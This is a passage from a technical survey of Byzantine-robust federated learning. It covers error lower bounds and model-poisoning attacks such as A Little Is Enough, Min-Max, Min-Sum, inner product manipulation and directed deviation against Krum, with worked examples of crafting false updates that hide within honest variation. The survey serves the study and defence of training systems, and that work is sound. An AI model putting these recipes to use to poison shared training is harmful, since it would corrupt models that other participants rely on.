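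A better rule can reduce this remaining error but not remove it. Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee anything unless f/n < 1/(2 + B²). Even below that limit, there are honest losses for which the final loss exceeds the best possible one by at least

(G² / 8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f),

where μ measures how sharply the average loss curves. With B = 0 the limit on f/n is the familiar one half. It drops to a third at B² = 1 and a quarter at B² = 2. With 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, the last factor is 0.33 at B² = 0, 1 at B² = 2 and 10 at B² = 2.9. At B² = 3 there is no guarantee left.

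The lower limit fits what Allouah and colleagues saw in training. They gave each honest client handwritten digits of a single class and had the Byzantine clients send reversed gradients. With all four robust rules they tried, training failed once Byzantine clients made up more than a quarter of all clients.

So far each client has computed its gradient on all its data. If clients use random batches, their updates also differ by chance, with variance σ². Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, prove that this adds an error of order κσ²/(1 − κB²), which momentum removes. The error from heterogeneity, of order κG²/(1 − κB²), remains even with momentum. To prove that these errors are unavoidable, they construct a rule whose error in every round is the largest the definition allows. Their lower bounds apply to (f, κ)-robust rules as a class, so a particular rule may do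 better.

### Byzantine clients that know nothing

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that some error is unavoidable even when the attacker is not clever. The proof starts from the server's difficulty with unusual updates. If the server discards one, it may lose an honest client's rare data, and if it keeps one, it may be following an attacker.

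As a numerical example, suppose the model has one parameter and the data of each of the seven clients favour some value of it. Each client's loss is half the squared distance from that value. Five clients favour 0 and two favour 1, and all seven follow the protocol exactly, including the Byzantine ones. The best model for the honest clients is 0 if the two that favour 1 are Byzantine, but 0.4 if two of those that favour 0 are Byzantine.

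Every message is the same in both worlds, however long training lasts, so the server ends up with the same model in both. Its safest choice is 0.2, which gives an excess loss of ½ × 0.2² = 0.02 in either world, while any other choice gives a larger loss in one of them. The formula also gives 0.02 with B = 0, G² = 0.24, μ = 1 and f/(n − 2f) = 2/3.

Allouah and colleagues use the same construction to derive the limit 1/(2 + B²). In their version, the n − 2f clients that are honest in both worlds have much flatter losses than the others, so they have little influence on the model. Once f/n reaches the limit, those losses can be made arbitrarily flat, and the error grows without bound.

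The Byzantine clients in these proofs act like honest clients with unusual data and never look at anyone else's update, so encrypting the honest updates would not reduce the unavoidable error. Allouah and colleagues also prove that robust gradient descent, with a suitable aggregation rule and f/n well below the limit, comes within a constant factor of this error even against a fully informed attacker. Full knowledge can therefore increase the damage by at most a constant factor when the honest data are as unfavourable as possible.

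The proof uses honest data chosen so that an attacker can do a lot of harm without seeing the honest updates. A real attacker has to take the honest clients' data as they are. To do similar damage, it must find a false update that is both harmful and plausible alongside the honest ones, and seeing those updates helps.

Blanc and Valiant measure a similar advantage for statistical samples. They prove that any algorithm that works against the oblivious adversary can be adapted to work against the adaptive one by collecting a larger sample and running the algorithm on a random part of it. The required sample size grows at most with about the fourth power of the original size.

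Some tasks do need more data when the attacker can see the sample. Suppose a source draws numbers at random from a set of unknown size, up to a million, and the task is to estimate the size. The estimate can be based on repeats, which start to appear after roughly a thousand draws. An adversary that can remove half the data cannot prevent repeats if it must decide how in advance, but if it sees the sample first, it can delete the duplicates, and the task then takes roughly a million draws. The result does not carry over directly to federated learning, where a group of ten hospitals cannot add thousands of members to offset what an attacker knows.

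The error from heterogeneity vanishes when G = 0, because the honest clients' gradients then all reach zero at the same model. Karimireddy and colleagues expect this of networks large enough to fit everyone's data. They prove that when G = 0, training converges to the true optimum despite Byzantine clients, provided B and the Byzantine share are small enough. The honest clients' updates become more alike as training goes on, so false updates become easier to spot.

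### Poisoned data and arbitrary updates

The containment argument also applies to what an attacker can send. A model poisoner can send any update that a data poisoner's training would produce, as *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out, so a bound for arbitrary updates also covers poisoned data. It is less clear whether arbitrary updates do more harm than poisoned data.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) describes how an attacker can turn a malicious update into a poisoned dataset by generating random inputs and labelling them as its desired model would. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, note that this result concerns plain averaging. For robust rules, they cite later work showing that poisoned data and malicious updates lead to similar guarantees on the training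 loss. They prove that the two attacks differ in generalisation, meaning how well the model's performance carries over to data it hasn't seen.

One way to measure instability is to change a single training example of one honest client, train again, and see how much the loss can change. Suppose f of n clients are Byzantine and the server uses SMEA, a rule that averages the n − f updates that vary least among themselves. Poisoned data then add an instability proportional to f/(n − f), while arbitrary updates add at least an amount proportional to √(f/(n − 2f)), provided that f is at least n/3. With 40 Byzantine clients out of 100, the two expressions are 0.67 and 1.41. With 49, they are 0.96 and 4.95.

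The second result depends on an attacker that watches the honest updates. Suppose a model has one parameter and 15 clients, five of them Byzantine. Of the ten honest clients, five send 1 in every round and five send −1. The Byzantine clients send 2. The ten values that vary least are the 2s and the 1s, so the parameter rises by 1.5 per round.

If one example changes so that an honest client sends 0 instead of 1, the attacker sees this and switches to sending an enormous number. The server discards the five Byzantine updates and averages the honest ones, so the parameter falls by 0.1 per round instead of rising by 1.5, a difference of 1.6. If the Byzantine clients had kept sending 2 regardless of the honest updates, the parameter would have risen by 1.4 per round, a difference of only 0.1.

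A data poisoner cannot react like this, because it fixes its data before training starts and its updates remain ordinary gradients. The theorem compares attackers that differ both in what they may send and in whether they can respond to what they see, so it does not isolate the effect of knowledge. But in the 15-client example, most of the damage comes from the attacker's response. The proof also requires at least a third of the clients to be Byzantine. For smaller shares, Boudou and colleagues have only simulations with 15 clients, in which arbitrary updates still did more harm than the worst data poisoning. They do not establish whether that gap is more than a constant factor.

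### Is the model too pessimistic?

Planning for the strongest attacker might lead operators to choose rules that are too cautious, and robust rules can lower accuracy when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients that held different digits, some of them rare. The mean reached an accuracy of 98.8%, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%, because Krum and the median mostly ignored the clients with rare digits. Averaging the updates in random pairs before applying the rule recovered part of the lost accuracy, raising Krum to 93.3% and the median to 95.6%.

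Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analyze the error when a server prepares for f̂ Byzantine clients and f are present. If f̂ is less than f, the error can be arbitrarily large. Otherwise, κ is at least f̂/(n − f − f̂). With 100 clients and no attacker, preparing for 20 Byzantine clients gives a κ of at least 0.25, and preparing for 40 gives at least 0.67.

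The formula depends on the number of Byzantine clients, not on what they know. The same number of blind attackers would give the same lower bound, because they can produce it by imitating honest clients with unusual data. The objection is therefore strongest against a high f̂, which an operator with few compromised devices can avoid. It also has some force against assuming full knowledge, because a server that could be sure its attackers were blind might discard only the obvious outliers and keep nearly all the honest updates. A worst-case bound would not reflect that gain.

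### Hidden constants and accuracy

Another objection is that the bounds are too loose to be useful. Theorems often state how the error grows with f and n but leave out the constants. The convergence theorem of Allouah and colleagues requires κB² < 1, so a larger κ means the honest clients have to be more alike. For 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, the formulas of Gaucher and colleagues, Bareilles and colleagues, and Chen, Zhang and Huang give the following upper bounds on κ.

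| Rule | κ is at most | B² must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Huber-type rule (limits the pull of distant updates) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.7 | 0.38 |
| Multi-Krum (m = n − f) | 4.4 | 0.23 |
| Median | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| Krum | 7.8 | 0.13 |
| Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing | 18.7 | 0.05 |
| Best that any rule could achieve | 0.33 | 3.0 |

Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it before the server applies the rule. With mixing, Krum's bound grows with f and n at the best possible rate, but its constant is 56, and it is the weakest bound in the table in this setting. The table ranks the rules by their proven upper bounds. A rule's true coefficient may be far below its bound, so the rules themselves may rank differently. Bareilles and colleagues found that some earlier bounds thought to be tight were loose.

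The theorems also don't guarantee accuracy. For neural networks, they guarantee only that the gradient becomes small on average over training, which can also happen when the model is poor. Allouah and colleagues compared their bound with the measured training loss on a regression task with 20 honest clients. The two had a similar shape as the number of Byzantine clients grew. But once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, the bound was higher than the loss before training started, so it was no longer informative.

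The lower bounds are harder to dismiss because they rule out better guarantees for every algorithm. Below those limits, estimating the size of the damage takes both a proof, which gives an upper bound, and a specific attack, which gives a lower one. For Krum with 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, Bareilles and colleagues put the robustness coefficient between 1.6 and 7.8. The lower figure comes from an attack in which 49 honest clients send 1, 31 send 0, and the 20 Byzantine clients also send 0. Krum returns 0, although the honest average is 0.61. A stronger attack or a better proof would narrow the range.

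## Attacks that hide within the spread of honest updates

When the server averages many honest updates, most of the differences between them cancel. If 80 honest clients send values with standard deviation σ for some parameter, their average typically misses the true average by only about 0.11σ. Twenty Byzantine clients can each deviate by σ, which is normal for any one client, but all in the same direction. In an average over 100 clients, they shift the parameter by 0.2σ, and they can repeat this every round.

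(f, κ)-robustness allows these attacks because it limits the server's error only to a multiple of the honest updates' spread. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed that honest updates vary so much, even on a task as simple as MNIST, that an attacker can stay within the normal variation and still ruin the model. Earlier defences could miss such attacks because they looked for updates far from the average.

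### A Little Is Enough

In *A Little Is Enough*, all f Byzantine clients send μ + zσ for each parameter, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the honest clients' values. The multiplier z is the same for every parameter.

Because σ is never negative, this formula pushes every parameter up. *FedSECA* (2024) and *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) subtract zσ instead, which pushes every parameter down. Either push helps the honest clients in some parameters and hurts them in others. It can still severely damage a neural network, probably because σ is often many times larger than μ in these networks, so the push outweighs the honest signal, and because its direction is the same every round. To test how large a shift is needed, Baruch and colleagues moved every worker's parameters and averaged as usual. A shift of one standard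 deviation cut accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 59.6% to 20.9%.

### How large z can be

Baruch and colleagues choose z by calculating how far from the average a false value can lie and still be the median. The attacker needs a majority of ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ clients at the false value or further out. It controls f clients, so it needs s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f honest clients whose values happen to lie further out.

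Their example has 50 clients, 24 of them Byzantine. A majority is 26, so s = 2. If two honest values lie above the false one, the 24 false copies rank 3rd to 26th from the top. The median is the average of the 25th and 26th values, which are both copies.

If the honest values follow a normal distribution, this fixes z. Two of the 26 honest values should lie above μ + zσ and 24 below it, so

Φ(z) = (n − f − s) / (n − f) = 24/26 ≈ 0.923, which gives z ≈ 1.43.

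Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean.

The first version of the paper gives z = 1.75 because it uses (n − s)/n = 48/50 = 0.96. That fraction treats the Byzantine clients' values as varying by chance, although they are all the same. At z = 1.75, only about one of the 26 honest values would lie further out on average. The chance that at least two do, as the attack requires, is 28%, compared with 60% at z = 1.43. A reviewer of the version that Baruch and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, corrected the fraction to (n − f − s)/(n − f). Some later work, such as *FedGEMS* (2021), still uses the older formula, so papers that compute z from the number of clients may use different values for the same n and f.

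An attacker facing only the median or trimmed mean doesn't need to keep false values close to the honest ones. Raising one input to either rule raises the output or leaves it unchanged, so values above every honest one move the output at least as far as μ + zσ does. Staying close helps against rules that discard distant values wherever they lie, such as Krum or the averaging step in Bulyan. Baruch and colleagues wanted one set of false updates that would work whichever defence the server used.

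The formula gives a much smaller z when the attacker controls fewer clients. In their main tests, Baruch and colleagues used 51 clients, 12 of them Byzantine, which gives s = 14 and z = 0.36, or 0.60 by the older formula. The attack worked even though they used larger values, z = 1.5 on MNIST and z = 1 on CIFAR-10, so the median argument doesn't fully explain its success. For Bulyan, part of the explanation is that its first step selects only 27 of the 51 updates. If all 12 Byzantine updates are among them, they make up 44% of the second step's input, and the same calculation for 27 clients gives z = 1.11.

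Later researchers mostly set z by hand. *FedSECA* reports that the value computed from client counts was ineffective in a federation of organisations, and uses one slightly above 1. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) uses 1, and *H+* (2025) uses 0.7. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) says that z ranges from 0 to 1, but the worked example of 24 clients out of 50 gives a z above 1. A defence that withstands *A Little Is Enough* at 0.7 may fail at 1.5, so a result is hard to interpret without the value of z.

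### Why distances do not expose the attack

Krum assumes that a false update must lie further from the honest ones than they lie from each other. With many parameters, this assumption fails. Suppose the honest updates scatter independently around a common mean, with standard deviation σ in each of the d parameters. In one parameter, the difference between two honest updates has variance 2σ². Summed over all the parameters, their squared distance is about

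2dσ².

The squared distance between two honest updates hardly varies when the number of parameters, d, is large. With a million parameters and normal noise of variance σ² in each, it typically deviates from its mean of 2dσ² by 0.14%, so any two honest updates are almost exactly the same distance apart.

Now take a false update at μ + zσ. In one parameter its distance from an honest value is zσ minus that client's own noise, and the average square of this is z²σ² + σ². Over all parameters, the squared distance is about

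(1 + z²)dσ².

If z is below 1, this squared distance is less than 2dσ², so the false update is closer to every honest client than any other honest client is. At z = 0.5 it is 1.25dσ², and a server that ranks updates by distance would rate the false one as the most typical.

An attacker can hide a deliberate shift within the spread of honest updates because every honest update is itself far from the average. Each contains its own random noise, a vector of length about σ√d, and these vectors point in unrelated directions. An attacker that starts from the average has no such noise, so it can add a shift of the same length.

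Krum leaves even more room, since the Byzantine clients can send identical updates and each then has f − 1 neighbours at distance zero. Writing out the scores under the same assumptions shows that Krum selects a false update as long as

z² < (n − 3) / (n − 2f − 1).

A single attacker gets z = 1, and ten attackers among 50 clients get z = 1.27. If the server discards exact duplicates, the attackers can add a little random noise to each copy, but the shift is then slightly smaller.

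*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* had already used the same allowed deviation in a different way. Its attacker sends the honest average plus γ times a chosen direction, using the largest γ that the aggregation rule accepts. For Krum, this γ grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters. The paper's main attack changes a single parameter, a kind of deviation that Bulyan removes. *A Little Is Enough* spreads the deviation over all the parameters, so each false value lies well inside the honest range and Bulyan does not remove it as an outlier.

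This problem is well known in statistics outside federated learning. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that nobody can identify the outliers one by one in high dimensions, even when together they move the average a long way. If the noise in d dimensions has σ = 1 and a fraction ε of the points are outliers, both the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the others) can be off by an amount of order ε√d. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) describes how a tight cluster of outliers can bias the plain average by the same order, even though no single outlier stands out.

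Some better estimators have an error that does not grow with d, but the guarantee that Diakonikolas and Kane state for one of them requires on the order of d/ε² samples. With a million parameters and a fifth of the clients Byzantine, that is about 25 million clients, ignoring constant factors.

### Min-Max and Min-Sum

*A Little Is Enough* takes its multiplier from a count of clients. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measure the honest updates instead and go as far as the measurements allow. Their false update is

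m = x̄ + γp,

where x̄ is the average of the honest updates x₁, x₂, …, p is a direction and γ says how far to go. They try three directions:

- −x̄/‖x̄‖, which points straight against the honest average and has length 1;
- minus the standard deviation of each parameter, which moves the parameters on which honest clients disagree most the furthest;
- −sign(x̄), which moves every parameter by the same amount against its honest sign.

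With the standard-deviation direction, m has the same formula as in *A Little Is Enough*, but with a minus sign and γ in place of z. Against most rules, the standard deviations did the most damage on CIFAR-10, the signs on MNIST, and the reversed average on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. An attacker can find the most harmful direction in advance by simulating the attack on its own data. If it controls 20 clients, for example, it can simulate 20 honest clients and four malicious ones and try all three directions. The directions ranked the same in the simulation as in the real attack.

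Shejwalkar and Houmansadr propose two limits on γ for an attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule. Min-Max requires that the false update be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

maxᵢ ‖m − xᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

Min-Sum compares sums of squared distances. The sum for the false update may not exceed the largest sum for any honest one:

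Σᵢ ‖m − xᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖².

In the example with honest values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the largest distance between honest values is 0.4. Under Min-Max, the false value must stay within 0.4 of 1.2, so it can be no lower than 0.8. Under Min-Sum, the largest sum of squared distances from one honest value to the others is 0.30. A false value of 1 − γ has the sum 5γ² + 0.10, so γ can be at most 0.2 and the lowest false value is again 0.8. Neither attack can achieve much with only one parameter.

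To find the largest γ, the attacker starts with a large value and checks the constraint, then lowers the value if it fails or raises it if it passes. The first step is half the starting value, each later step is half the one before, and the search stops when the changes are tiny. In this example, the attacker tries 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which fail, then 0.125 and 0.1875, which pass, then 0.219, which fails, and closes in on 0.2. The pseudocode in the paper halves the step once too often, so as printed it can't go below half the starting value and never finds 0.2 from a start of 1. For attacks on a known rule, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use the same search but check whether the rule itself accepts the update.

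Min-Sum doesn't actually need a search. For any point, the sum of squared distances to the honest updates equals their number times the squared distance from x̄, plus a constant that is the same for every point. The constant cancels from both sides, which leaves

‖m − x̄‖ ≤ maxᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖.

The false update may lie in any direction from the honest average, as far away as the farthest honest update. With independent noise, this distance is about σ√d. Min-Max gives nearly the same limit, because the squared distance from the false update to an honest one is dσ² plus the square of the shift, and this total must not exceed 2dσ².

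Whether Min-Max or Min-Sum has the looser constraint depends on how the honest updates are arranged. If half of them lie at distance R on one side of their average and the other half at distance R on the opposite side, Min-Max allows a sideways shift of 1.73R and Min-Sum only R. But if 39 honest updates coincide and a fortieth lies at distance R from them, Min-Max allows 0.22R and Min-Sum 0.98R. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute the attacks' different results to Min-Max having a much larger search radius than Min-Sum, which is not true in general.

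The two attacks usually beat *A Little Is Enough* because, by the same arithmetic, they can make a larger shift. With ten Byzantine clients out of 50, the client-count formula gives z = 0.25, while the constraints of both attacks allow a shift equivalent to z = 1.

### One round, worked through

In an illustrative example, 50 clients, ten of them Byzantine, train a model with a million parameters. The noise in each parameter of an honest update has standard deviation σ = 0.001, so the noise vector has a length of about σ√d = 1. Without noise, the honest clients would send an update of length 0.1, spread evenly over the parameters, so the signal in each parameter is a tenth of σ.

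Suppose the attacker knows the noise-free update, as it could if it had the honest clients' data. It starts from that update and shifts its false updates by the full length of 1 against the honest direction. This puts them at 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 along that direction. They are about 1.41 from an honest update, the same distance as between two honest updates.

The server uses Multi-Krum and averages the 40 updates with the lowest scores. Each score covers 38 neighbours. A false update has nine copies at distance zero and 29 honest neighbours at squared distance 2, for a score of 58. An honest update scores about 76. Multi-Krum therefore keeps all ten false updates and 30 of the honest ones, and the step along the honest direction is

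(30 × 0.1 + 10 × (−0.9)) / 40 = −0.15.

Without the attack, the honest clients would have moved the model by +0.1. The attack instead moves it in the opposite direction, by more than 0.1.

The same calculation works for the other rules if the noise is normally distributed. The figure for Bulyan assumes that its first step selects all ten false updates.

| Rule | Step without an attack | Step under the attack |
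|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 50 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Multi-Krum (m = 40) | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Trimmed mean (10 dropped at each end) | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Median | 0.10 | −0.22 |
| Bulyan | 0.10 | about −0.8 |
| Krum | 0.10 | −0.90 |

Every robust rule does worse than the mean against this attack. Multi-Krum discards ten updates, all of them honest, so the attackers' share rises from 20% to 25%. Krum applies a single false update without averaging it with any others. Baruch and colleagues found the same pattern in training: plain averaging did best against their attack, Krum did worst, and Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean. The mean does better only because the attackers keep their updates close to the honest ones. If a server switched to the mean, a single client could throw off the average by sending −100.

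A server that measured the updates along the honest direction would catch the attack immediately, because the honest clients would be at 0.1, give or take 0.001, and the attackers at −0.9. But the server doesn't know that direction beforehand, and a plain distance combines the difference along it with the noise from all the other directions.

### What each attack needs to know

None of the three attacks uses the aggregation rule. They differ in how much they need from the honest updates.

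| Attack | From the honest updates | Besides |
|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough* | Average and standard deviation of each parameter | n and f, to compute z |
| Min-Max | Average, the distance from each update to the false one, and the largest distance between any two | A direction |
| Min-Sum | Average, and the distance from it to the most remote update | A direction |

Min-Max and Min-Sum also need the standard deviations if the attacker chooses that direction. Only Min-Max needs the individual updates, and the attacker uses them only to compute distances.

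With partial knowledge, the attacker takes these figures from its own clients instead. A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* complained that the submission didn't say whether the twelve malicious workers in the tests had seen the honest data. *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* (2025) classes all three attacks as partial-knowledge. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr run all three with full and with partial knowledge.

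In the million-parameter example, the strength of the attack depends heavily on which updates the attacker averages. The step of −0.15 assumes that the attacker knows the noise-free update. If it sees only the 40 honest updates, their average is off by a noise vector of length 0.16, which is longer than the noise-free update itself. The reversed direction is then only partly right, and Multi-Krum's step along the true honest direction is about −0.03. If the attacker instead averages ten updates of its own, the error has length 0.32 and the step is about +0.02, so training slows to a quarter of its normal speed but still moves forward.

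An attacker can estimate the size of the shift much more easily than its direction. With independent noise, any two honest-looking updates are about 1.41 times as far from each other as each is from the mean, so updates from ten clients are enough to estimate how far a false update can go without standing out.

### Why heterogeneity gives the attacker more room

All three attacks scale with the differences between honest updates, including those caused by differences in the clients' data. If differences in the data double σ to 0.002 in the example, an attacker that still knows the noise-free update can shift by 2 instead of 1, and Multi-Krum's step changes from −0.15 to −0.4.

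Shejwalkar and Houmansadr divided MNIST and Purchase among clients more and more unevenly. As the split became more uneven, every model-poisoning attack they tried had a greater impact against both Multi-Krum and the median. They attribute this to the rules' difficulty in telling false updates from unusual honest ones.

However, a looser Min-Max limit does not always let a malicious update get further past the server's rule. On FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting, the Min-Max attack had almost no effect on Krum. The distance between the two honest updates furthest apart sets the Min-Max limit, so a few unusual writers can loosen it considerably. Krum scores each update only by its distance to its nearest neighbours, so it still picked from where the honest updates lay close together, and the malicious updates were too far out to be chosen.

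## Attacks that reverse the direction of learning

A model improves when its parameters move roughly in the direction of the honest average. An aggregation rule can keep its output close to that average and still move a parameter the wrong way. Suppose a rule guarantees an output within 0.2 of the honest average. If the average is 1.0, the output is at least 0.8 and the parameter moves in the right direction. If the average is 0.1, the output may be −0.1, which moves the parameter in the opposite direction.

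In a model with many parameters, an attack reverses the direction of learning when the aggregate has a negative inner product with the honest average. That can happen only if the distance between the two exceeds the length of the honest average. Early in training, the honest average may be long enough to rule this out. As the model approaches a minimum, the average shrinks towards zero, but random batches and differences in the clients' data still keep the honest updates apart, so the attacker has more room to reverse the direction.

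No aggregation rule can close this gap entirely. Gaucher and colleagues restate a lower bound on both the loss and the gradient. For any algorithm, some choice of the honest clients' losses leaves it at a model where the squared length of the gradient is at least (G²/4) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f). With 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, and B = 0, the gradient's length is at least 0.29G.

### Inner product manipulation

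Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, turned this weakness into an attack. Every Byzantine client sends

−ε · x̄,

where x̄ is the average of the honest updates and ε is a positive number. They call the attack inner product manipulation, and argue that a rule should count as Byzantine-tolerant only if the inner product of the true gradient and the average aggregate is not negative.

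They present this as a correction to earlier work that bounded only distances, but that description does not quite fit Krum. Blanchard and colleagues' definition of resilience already requires a positive inner product, and Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) had reproduced that definition a year earlier in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*. Their stronger point is that Krum's guarantee fails near a minimum, where the gradient is small compared with the noise.

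Against the plain mean, the attack needs a fairly large ε. The honest clients contribute (n − f)x̄ to the sum and the Byzantine clients subtract εf·x̄, so the mean reverses direction once ε exceeds (n − f)/f, which is 4 when 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine. Against the median and Krum, the best ε depends on how the rule treats outliers.

### Large values against the median

Xie and colleagues give an example with one parameter. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two Byzantine clients send −4 and −2. The sorted list is −4, −2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, so the median is −0.1 and the parameter moves the wrong way. If both Byzantine clients had sent −0.01 instead (ε = 0.1), the median would have been −0.01, a much weaker reversal. In this example, increasing ε strengthens the reversal until the false values lie below every honest one, after which it makes no difference.

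Their theorem covers the case n = 2f + 1, where the Byzantine clients are as numerous as the median can tolerate. It assumes that the honest updates have the same expected value g and that each parameter has a variance of at least σ². If every parameter satisfies

|gⱼ| < σ / √(n − f − 1),

there are Byzantine updates for which the average output of the median has a negative inner product with g.

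In the proof, all f false values lie below the honest ones, for a parameter that should rise. The middle of the 2f + 1 values is then the smallest honest value. The smallest of N numbers is at least s/√(N − 1) below their average, where s is their standard deviation, so it is negative if the average is less than that distance. In the example, s is 0.163 and N is 3, so the smallest value is at least 0.115 below the average of 0.1 and is therefore negative.

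The proof then replaces s, the standard deviation of the numbers in one round, with σ, the standard deviation of the distribution they come from. This step fails for skewed distributions. Suppose there are 12 Byzantine clients and 13 honest ones, and each honest client sends 100 with a probability of 1% and 0 otherwise. Then g is 1, σ is about 9.9 and the limit is 2.9, so the theorem's condition holds. But the median always lies within the range of the honest values, and none of those is negative, so no attack can make the median negative.

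For normally distributed noise, the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary. The smallest of 13 values lies on average 1.67σ below their mean, so the attack reverses a parameter whose expected value is below 1.67σ, whereas the theorem requires it to be below 0.29σ. Xie and colleagues proved in 2018 that the median is resilient if the length of g exceeds √(n − f) · √d · σ, which is 3.6σ per parameter for 13 honest clients if all parameters have equal gradients. Between 1.67σ and 3.6σ, neither result determines whether the median is resilient.

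A smaller group of attackers can reverse fewer parameters. With 20 Byzantine clients out of 100 and the same kind of noise, attackers who send values beyond the honest range shift the median by about 0.32σ, so they can reverse only parameters whose honest average is smaller than that in magnitude.

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 12 of them Byzantine, and began the attack after training had made some progress. The median failed at ε = 10 and at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0, the Byzantine clients sent only zeros, and training stopped making progress. The median of 12 zeros and 13 honest values is zero unless all the honest values have the same sign, so most parameters stopped changing. At ε = −10, the false updates pointed the same way as the honest ones, and training went well.

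These results also explain why the median had looked safer in earlier tests. In those tests, Yin and colleagues had corrupted the labels on the Byzantine clients, replacing each digit with nine minus that digit. Xie and colleagues think this probably puts some false values above the honest ones and some below, so that they partly cancel. An attacker can move the median further by putting all the false values on one side.

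### Small values against Krum

Krum discards updates that lie far from the others, so the attack fails if ε is too large. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with six honest values, 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.22, and three Byzantine values of −0.1. Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, and returns the value with the lowest score. The nearest neighbours of each Byzantine value are the other two Byzantine values and the honest values 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1. If the Byzantine clients had sent −0.4, their score would have been 0.34 and Krum would have returned the honest value 0.14.

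The theorem for Krum has more conditions:

- n = 2f + 3, the largest share of Byzantine clients that Krum allows;
- every honest update lies within ‖x̄‖ of the honest average x̄;
- any two honest updates are at least β apart, and ε‖x̄‖ is at most β;
- n − f > 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

Under these conditions Krum selects −εx̄. Each false update has f − 1 copies at distance zero, so only two honest neighbours add to its score. Each is at most (2 + ε)‖x̄‖ away, so the score is at most 2(2 + ε)²‖x̄‖². An honest update's score counts n − f − 2 neighbours, none closer than ε‖x̄‖, so it is at least (n − f − 2)ε²‖x̄‖². With enough clients, the false updates have the lower score.

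The last condition becomes harder to meet as ε shrinks. At ε = 1, meeting it takes 21 honest and 18 Byzantine clients, but at ε = 0.1 it takes 885 and 882. Xie and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 14 honest and 11 Byzantine clients, which meet the condition only if ε is above 1.38. Yet Krum withstood the attack at ε = 10 and failed at 0.1, 0.5 and 1, none of which the theorem covers.

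The distance calculation for independent noise fits the test better. With 25 clients, 11 of them Byzantine, Krum accepts a false update if it lies within about 3.3σ√d of the honest average x̄, where σ√d is the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient. The update −εx̄ lies (1 + ε)‖x̄‖ from x̄, so at ε = 0.1 Krum accepts it if ‖x̄‖ is less than about 3σ√d. At ε = 10, ‖x̄‖ must be less than about 0.30σ√d. Averaging the 14 honest updates leaves noise of length 0.27σ√d, so Krum would then accept the attack only when the true gradient had almost vanished.

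Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against an attacker that knew the honest updates and sent the opposite vector, scaled to a large length. Krum withstood it, but Xie and colleagues point out that this was essentially their own attack with a poorly chosen ε.

### Directed deviation

Inner product manipulation fixes ε in advance. Fang and colleagues, working at about the same time, had the attacker solve an optimisation problem in every round. Let u be the aggregate if nobody attacks and u′ the aggregate under attack. For each parameter j, let sⱼ be 1 if the parameter would rise without the attack and −1 if it would fall. The attacker chooses its f updates to maximise

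s₁(u₁ − u′₁) + s₂(u₂ − u′₂) + … + s_d(u_d − u′_d).

Each term measures how far the attack moves one parameter against its honest direction. If a parameter would have risen by 0.1 and instead falls by 0.2, it contributes 0.3. Fang and colleagues call this the directed deviation goal. A parameter that the honest clients would barely change counts as much as one they would change a lot, whereas the inner product weights each parameter by the size of its gradient.

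**Krum.** The problem is hard to solve exactly, because Krum's choice jumps from one update to another as the attacker varies its own. Fang and colleagues simplify it by restricting the main false update to the form −λs, which starts from the global model the server sent out and moves every parameter by the same amount λ against its honest direction. They also tried starting from the update Krum would have picked without the attack, but found that less effective.

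The attacker then has the other f − 1 Byzantine clients send nearly the same update as the main one, so the main update has to be close to only n − 2f − 1 honest updates (59 with 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine). The attacker assumes these supporting updates are exact copies when searching for λ, then places them at random within a distance of 0.01 of the main update to hide the duplication.

What remains is to find the largest λ for which Krum selects the false update. Fang and colleagues prove that it cannot exceed

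√(S / ((n − 2f − 1)d)) + R/√d,

where S is the lowest Krum score among the honest updates when they are compared only with each other, and R is the length of the longest honest update. The attacker starts there, runs Krum, and halves λ until Krum selects the false update or λ falls below 0.00001.

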